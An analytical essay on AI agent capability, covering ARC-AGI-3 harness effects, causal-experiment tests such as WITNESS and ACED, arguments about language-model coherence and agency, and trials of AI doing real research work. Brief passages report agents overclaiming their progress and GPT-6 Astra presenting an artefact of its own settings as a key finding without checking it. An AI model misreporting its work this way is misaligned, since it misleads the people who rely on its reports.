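Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score per model. It is presumably an adapter score, because the table's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the adapter scores in Faisal's report. But the table's 7.8% for GPT-5.6 comes from the standard harness, so comparing the two generations of OpenAI models there overstates the improvement. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its own coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

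Many recent models remain far behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored less than 3% in October and November. Yet Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a model sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The main difference is that ARC-AGI-2 supplies the examples, while a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to produce them by acting. A model can therefore be good at finding the rule behind examples it is given and still do badly when it has to collect its own. But part of the gap may come from memory, since ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require a model to remember hundreds of moves.

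### What the agent carries from one move to the next

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one turn to the next. At each turn, the standard harness sends the model the current state of the game and prompts it for an action. It keeps the model's visible reply, which can include notes for later turns, but discards the hidden reasoning. If the model spent a long time working out that a key rotates a bridge and didn't write it down, it has to work it out again.

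The Provider Adapter keeps the agent's hidden reasoning between turns. When the conversation becomes too long, it replaces older material with a summary, which is called "compaction". A factory agent on the standard harness has only its notes from earlier turns, while one on the adapter also has the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

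GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning show how much the memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Without it, more effort mostly helps, but low effort scores worse than no reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does all its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, losing the hidden reasoning lowers Astra's score at low effort by more than doing that reasoning raises it.

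On runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast, which makes sense if the agent no longer has to rediscover what it knew.

The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to record, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with it. The score with the adapter is a better guide to whether GPT-6 Astra can discover a game's rules at all, because a working agent would normally have its developer's memory features. The large gap between the scores also fits the theorem that an agent working in several environments needs a memory that distinguishes them.

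### Writing the rules down and checking them

The theorems on world models let us infer a model from an agent's success. ARC Prize's recordings of GPT-6 Astra are more direct evidence, because the agent wrote its model down. In a game with parts that extend and rotate, its notes list the length of each part, the cells to click to lengthen or shorten it, and a sequence of changes that should solve the level. In another game, the notes record the turn number, the player's position, the direction it faces and whether it is carrying anything. Nobody gave Astra this notation. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information in less space.

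Astra went further in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run programs. In the maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a path, then added one for combat and another for the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which tested whether its plausible account of the rules was correct. If the program predicts that a patrol will turn left and the patrol turns right, the mismatch reveals the error in the agent's model before it loses a level.

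The Twin study built this procedure into its harness, which writes a model of the game and checks it. This raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 to 93.3%.

A similar procedure works with open models that anyone can download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. Each agent tests a hypothesis about the rules with a short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful programs in files that it can still read after the earlier conversation is gone. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It learned about the test games only from its notes and the text in its context, without further training on those games.

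An agent should record the hypotheses it rejects, because if it records only what worked, it may forget a wrong idea and test it again. Each repeated test also uses up actions, and the scoring formula squares that loss.

These scores reflect the whole system, including the work of the people who designed the harness. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses using three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. This shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves well enough to win, but also that a harness developed on a few games may fail on the next one. This objection applies less to Frieder's entry, which had to play games its designer had not seen, though the designer still knew what kind of game to expect.

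### Comparing models with people

ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people, even in games the agents solved, and this was true of earlier systems. The network that won a 2025 preview competition, for example, learned which actions would change the image and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying so many actions that some of them worked.

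GPT-6 Astra's results contradicted this expectation. At maximum effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. According to ARC Prize, frontier models tend either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as people, or not to understand it at all.

The comparison favours Astra because it can examine every cell of the grid and think at length before each move without lowering its score. The people had a 90-minute session for about nine games, and their median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. They also had little reason to save actions, since the bonus of $5 per game depended on winning. But the comparison also favours the humans, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so on hard levels Astra is compared with the better players.

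Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. An agent that needs few actions is worth the extra cost if each action is slow or dangerous, such as when every experiment stops a factory. A less careful agent that tries more actions may be the better choice if they are quick and safe.

The total number of actions also doesn't measure how well an agent explores. Suppose one person takes 20 actions to learn the rules and 10 to carry out the solution, while another learns the rules in 5 but takes a roundabout route of 25, so both take 30 in total. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests separating the two parts by comparing a player's first attempt with the shortest solution by someone who already knows the rules. The difference is roughly the number of actions the player needed to learn the rules. Making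 this comparison for each level would show whether Astra's advantage comes from better experiments or from better planning afterwards.

### Finding the rules and using them

WITNESS, a test from September 2026, more directly separates discovering a system's rules from using them. The best of 18 models solved only 24% of its private levels. On the validation levels, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to find the rules itself and 97.8 when it received them.

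Opus 5 scored 40.1 points below a perfect score without the rules, and giving it the rules recovered 37.9 of those points. So on these levels it could almost always plan a solution once it knew the rules, and nearly all of its difficulty was in discovering them. The private levels may also be harder to plan, so the difficulty might not divide the same way there.

Once Opus 5 had the rules, better planning would have added at most about two points to its score on the validation levels, while better experiments, or better conclusions from them, could have added almost 38. This suggests that a developer who knows how a system works should explain it to the agent, since even a capable model may fail to discover a rule that it could easily use.

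### Fifteen experiments on a broken system

ACED, from October 2026, is closer to an engineer's work. The agent faces a system whose causal model is hidden, can run 15 experiments, and has to repair the system. Its repair passed in the following share of cases:

| Model | Repairs accepted on ACED | ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 96.37% |
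| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | – |

The two OpenAI models solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 but failed most of ACED, so the tests' conflicting results can't come only from testing different models. The models almost never repaired a system whose failure had two independent causes.

Two causes are much harder to find than one. Suppose a machine has six parts that might be worn out, and it stalls if any of them is. If only one is worn, an agent that replaces one part at a time, putting the old part back after each failed test, will find it within six tests. But if two are worn, all six tests fail, because each leaves at least one worn part in place. An agent that stops there will wrongly conclude that none of the parts causes the stall.

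The agent could then replace the parts in pairs. There are 15 pairs, so in the worst case this takes 21 tests in total, which is more than ACED allows. A better plan is to replace all six parts at once. The machine starts, so the fault is among them. The agent then puts the old parts back one at a time, keeping the other five new, and the machine stalls only when one of the two worn parts is back in. This takes seven tests.

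| Plan | Most tests needed, one worn part | Most tests needed, two worn parts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one part at a time | 6 | Never succeeds |
| Replace single parts, then pairs | 6 | 21 |
| Replace all six, then put each old part back | 7 | 7 |

The last plan wastes a test if only one part has worn out, so an agent that expects a single cause has no reason to choose it. To find two causes, the agent must consider that there may be more than one before it has evidence of a second. Expecting a single cause can also make it stop too soon. If each worn part adds to the number of breakdowns, replacing one would reduce them, and the agent might report success while the other part kept causing breakdowns.

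Models do much better when they are given the causal question, as on CLadder, where even the older GPT-5.5 got nearly all the answers right with reasoning. In ACED, agents have to decide which effects to ask about, so an agent that calculates every answer correctly can still fail by never asking about a second cause.

### Why one model can score 99.9% and 43%

ARC-AGI-3 removes several difficulties that investigators usually face. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a single trial can show what a key does. Some games also let the player undo an action. The game signals when the player has completed a level, so an agent with a wrong theory usually finds out.

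A factory offers none of this. Suppose an agent hopes that unplugging the warning light will reduce faults from 5% of mornings to 1.25%. It unplugs the light for 20 mornings and sees no faults. This would happen 36% of the time if unplugging did nothing and 78% of the time if it worked as hoped, so the result is only weak evidence. For 100 fault-free mornings, the chances are 0.6% and 28%, which is much better evidence but takes more than three months to collect.

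The number of experiments allowed also matters. ARC-AGI-3 allows 250 actions on a level where the human baseline is 50, while ACED allows 15 for a whole system. Astra uses far fewer actions than it could, so a larger allowance can't be the only reason for its success. But the extra actions let an agent recover from a badly chosen experiment, while on ACED a few bad choices may leave too few experiments to finish the investigation.

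Practice may be another reason. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have absorbed many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the same matching of numbers to colours as those tests, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the colours. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones to make this harder. Still, a developer could train a model on thousands of invented grid games with hidden rules. The model would learn that keys often move an object and that the first level teaches the basic rule, and it could use this in a game it had never seen. It would be skilled at exploring such games, but that skill might not help much with a different kind of system, such as a broken machine.

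The newest models could narrow the gap. WITNESS and ACED appeared before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, and WITNESS also appeared before Gemini 4. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5, the weakest of the three models on ACED. The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months, so ACED's October results may soon be out of date.

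## Can a system be a capable agent without these properties?

A system can be very capable in one setting and still lack the causal understanding it needs in another, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results show. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system is an agent at all. Some argue that language models can't be agents because of how they work. Others think a system is an agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as one.

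### The likeliest answer and the best one

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that a next-word predictor can't make fully coherent choices, however much data its developers train it on. A predictor picks the likeliest continuation of a text, while an agent picks the action with the best expected result. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. It then outputs the most probable word or picks one at random according to the probabilities.
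2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities respect meaning. If "yes" has a probability of 40% after "Is A true?", then "no" has 40% after "Is A not true?".
3. The model remains uncertain about which preference or probability the text will express next, because its training text varies.
4. When it answers related questions separately, the likeliest answers may not fit together.

Suppose a model has to choose between actions A, B and C, two at a time, and its word probabilities reflect four possible rankings:

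| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the model answers "A" with 60% probability when the choice is between A and B. In the same way, it chooses B over C and C over A with 60% probability each. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a trader can exploit this cycle to take money from it repeatedly.

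Goldstein has a similar example for probabilities, with two events that can't both happen. The model considers three forecasts:

| Forecast | Model's probability for the forecast | Event A | Event B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The third answer is 30% because the last two forecasts agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sell the bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, so the first two would add up to the third.

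### After post-training and with reasoning

Goldstein considers post-training irrelevant because the model still picks words by their probabilities. But his argument also depends on the model being uncertain enough, and post-training can change that. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answer to every pair follows that ranking. For example, if "A, B, C" rises to 55% and the others fall to 15% each, C ranks above A only 45% of the time, so the cycle disappears.

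He replies that training penalises extreme predictions, and that a good predictor of varied text should stay uncertain. This is reasonable for pre-training, but post-training can make token probabilities much more extreme. If post-training rewards good actions, the most likely action can also be the best one.

A model could be 99% certain of each of its answers and still be incoherent, for example if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Several models did have such cycles when they compared moral principles. Post-training therefore doesn't make a model coherent, although it does remove the guarantee that the model will be incoherent.

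Reasoning mode weakens the argument further, though Goldstein doesn't discuss it. A model can write out the three forecasts and average them before it answers. Once it has written "12% + 3% + 6% =", the most likely continuation is "21%", which is also the correct sum. Goldstein does accept that a powerful model could be coherent within one conversation, because its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Written reasoning helps in the same way on a single question, because the model continues from its earlier steps.

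Coherence is still hardest to maintain across separate conversations, because the model may reason differently in each. Yet the best models in Potash's tests were close to coherent even then. Goldstein has found a real source of incoherence, but he doesn't show that it has to stay large enough to matter.

He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that turn against them. He adds that short conversations may be safer, since a model that sees its earlier trades can escape the pump. This seems a weak safeguard, because an agent doing long and valuable work will almost always have a record of what it has done.

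### An agent without its own memory

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language model agents don't meet the conditions we normally expect of an agent. These conditions are that observers can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent, both during a task and on later occasions, and that its actions and descriptions don't contradict one another.

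They trace the problem to four features of language models. A model keeps no record from one call to the next, its answers are partly random, and small changes in wording can change them a lot. It also deals with the world only through text, which may leave things out. They say that adding the earlier conversation to the prompt makes an agent more consistent, but that its persistence then depends on how someone selects and summarises that text.

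The model alone doesn't persist in the way a person does. But two of the four features, randomness and sensitivity to wording, are matters of degree, and newer models are better at keeping to a goal under pressure.

Perrier and Bennett compare agents with companies. A company has no body or single mind, but they say that stable institutions such as the law give it an identity. A harness that preserves an agent's goals, records and permissions could do much the same for the agent. However, the models that took over the drifting investment fund all inherited the same history, and only some of them corrected the drift, so what the agent did next still depended on the model.

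### Whether a world model has to be explicit

Perrier and Bennett also question whether a language model can have a world model in the usual sense when it keeps no state that changes along with the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a related argument that reliable AI needs explicit symbolic models that a program can look up and update. An ordinary chess program, for example, stores which piece is on each square and removes a bishop when it is captured. A network trained on lists of moves has to work out the position from the moves, and it might play correctly for 40 moves and then try to move a captured bishop.

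The network that predicted orbits supports part of this view, because it could have calculated forces too if it had contained an explicit law of gravity. But the theorems on world models don't require any particular format, so a network could spread the information across its numbers, as the Othello network does with the board.

An explicit model is therefore useful but not necessary, at least for the tasks those theorems cover. Agents can also now write their own, as GPT-6 Astra did with its programs for the maze game.

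### Beliefs and desires as predictions

Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This test does not require knowing what is inside the system. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to language models in 2025.

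The strictest standard for agency requires behaviour that satisfies all the axioms of decision theory, which would probably exclude people too. A looser standard allows mistakes. Goldstein imagines an organism that does what best serves its goals in 95% of its decisions and chooses at random in the rest. We would still describe it as pursuing those goals. He thinks language models are different because their token probabilities already explain everything they do, including the mistakes.

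A complete account of someone's brain might also explain all their actions without mentioning beliefs. We would still predict that a person who expects rain will take an umbrella, because reasoning from their beliefs is far easier than simulating their brain. Attributing beliefs to a model can be useful for the same reason. Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' decisions from a single number per case, so an interpretationist can reasonably say that those models have beliefs about who has kidney disease.

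The case for attributing desires to models is weaker. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, attributing a preference to a model helped predict what the model would pick, but not how well it would work to get it.

### How a checker makes up for poor calibration

In 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics, many in a form that a computer could check. In a proof language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program rejects any proof with a step that doesn't.

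Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt but reports 99% confidence every time. Its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones. But if it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A system that combines the model with a proof checker will then identify the correct proof, even though the model is still badly calibrated.

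Even with a proof checker, better calibration would save money, because the model could abandon hopeless attempts early. The checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Imperfect checkers are much less useful. Suppose the same system writes 500 programs, 5 of them correct, and a set of tests passes all the correct ones along with 5% of the wrong ones. About 30 programs pass, but only one in six is correct, so the user again needs to know how far to trust each answer.

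Most work doesn't have even a checker like that. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and web apps, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5%. Human judges can also act as checkers, but no client will review 500 versions of a building design.

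A reliable score isn't always enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure their progress by running experiments, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The article's subtitle says AI "will claim otherwise", which suggests overconfidence as well.

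### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its employees do. Its latest trial, in November 2026, covered six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

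An October trial of slightly older models gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and made one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. They stress that if an employee had submitted the work, every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

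One failure involved both causal understanding and confidence. Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking an effect of its own settings for a property of the models. It was apparently too confident in this conclusion to check it. Rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have shown the mistake.

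The models could also suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Similarly, much of the difficulty in WITNESS and ACED was in choosing informative experiments.

Other failures don't fit any of the three properties. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information in its chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The model mainly lacked a sense of what a reader needs. None of the failures Hong and colleagues describe involved an agent changing its goal. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly thinks that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

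### Random errors and consistent ones

An agent that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time may not be pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these kinds of failure by giving models the same task many times and using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100:

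| Agent's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 85 half the time, 105 half the time | 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |

The researchers call the last column "error-incoherence". It measures only the share of an agent's error that is random, so an agent that is nearly always right can still have a high value. This differs from coherence among an agent's preferences or probabilities.

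The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The random share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To account for that, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had a much higher random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

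This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes random errors, because a model that starts badly may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The random share of errors didn't consistently fall as models got larger. Among Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions, but on the hardest, their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones.

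Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results only partly support this. All the main tests had a known right answer, and the models date from 2025. Varied results also don't rule out a stable goal, since a chess player who always wants to win can lose in many ways. The researchers warn that consistent errors could dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

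Random errors are easier to fix from outside the model. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For the third agent in the table, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and the total error from 125 to 50. The total error won't fall below 25 however many answers we average. Averaging also fails when an action can't be undone, such as shutting down a factory, because the agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

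### The model or the whole system

A system can have a property that its model lacks, because the harness can include a checker, an average over several answers or a file of notes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed a harness that kept its reasoning to get its best score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar effect on safety. In computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra was better at avoiding unintended results with the extra protections OpenAI normally supplies.

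Whether to test the whole system or the model alone depends on the decision. A factory owner who wants to know whether an agent will look after the machines should test the whole system, because only the system's actions affect the machines. A developer who plans to put the same model into a new harness needs to know what the model can do without the old one. A good score achieved with a proof checker is weak evidence of how well the model will do in a job where nobody can check the answer.

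The properties also differ in how much a harness can supply. A harness can store a goal and show it to the model again, but the model still has to be inclined to follow it. It can use a checker's result in place of the model's confidence where a checker exists, and it can run a causal model that somebody has written as a program. It is much harder to build a harness that makes an agent suspect a second fault, or notice that its own token limit caused the failures it is studying. A developer can add a check for either mistake, but only after thinking of it.
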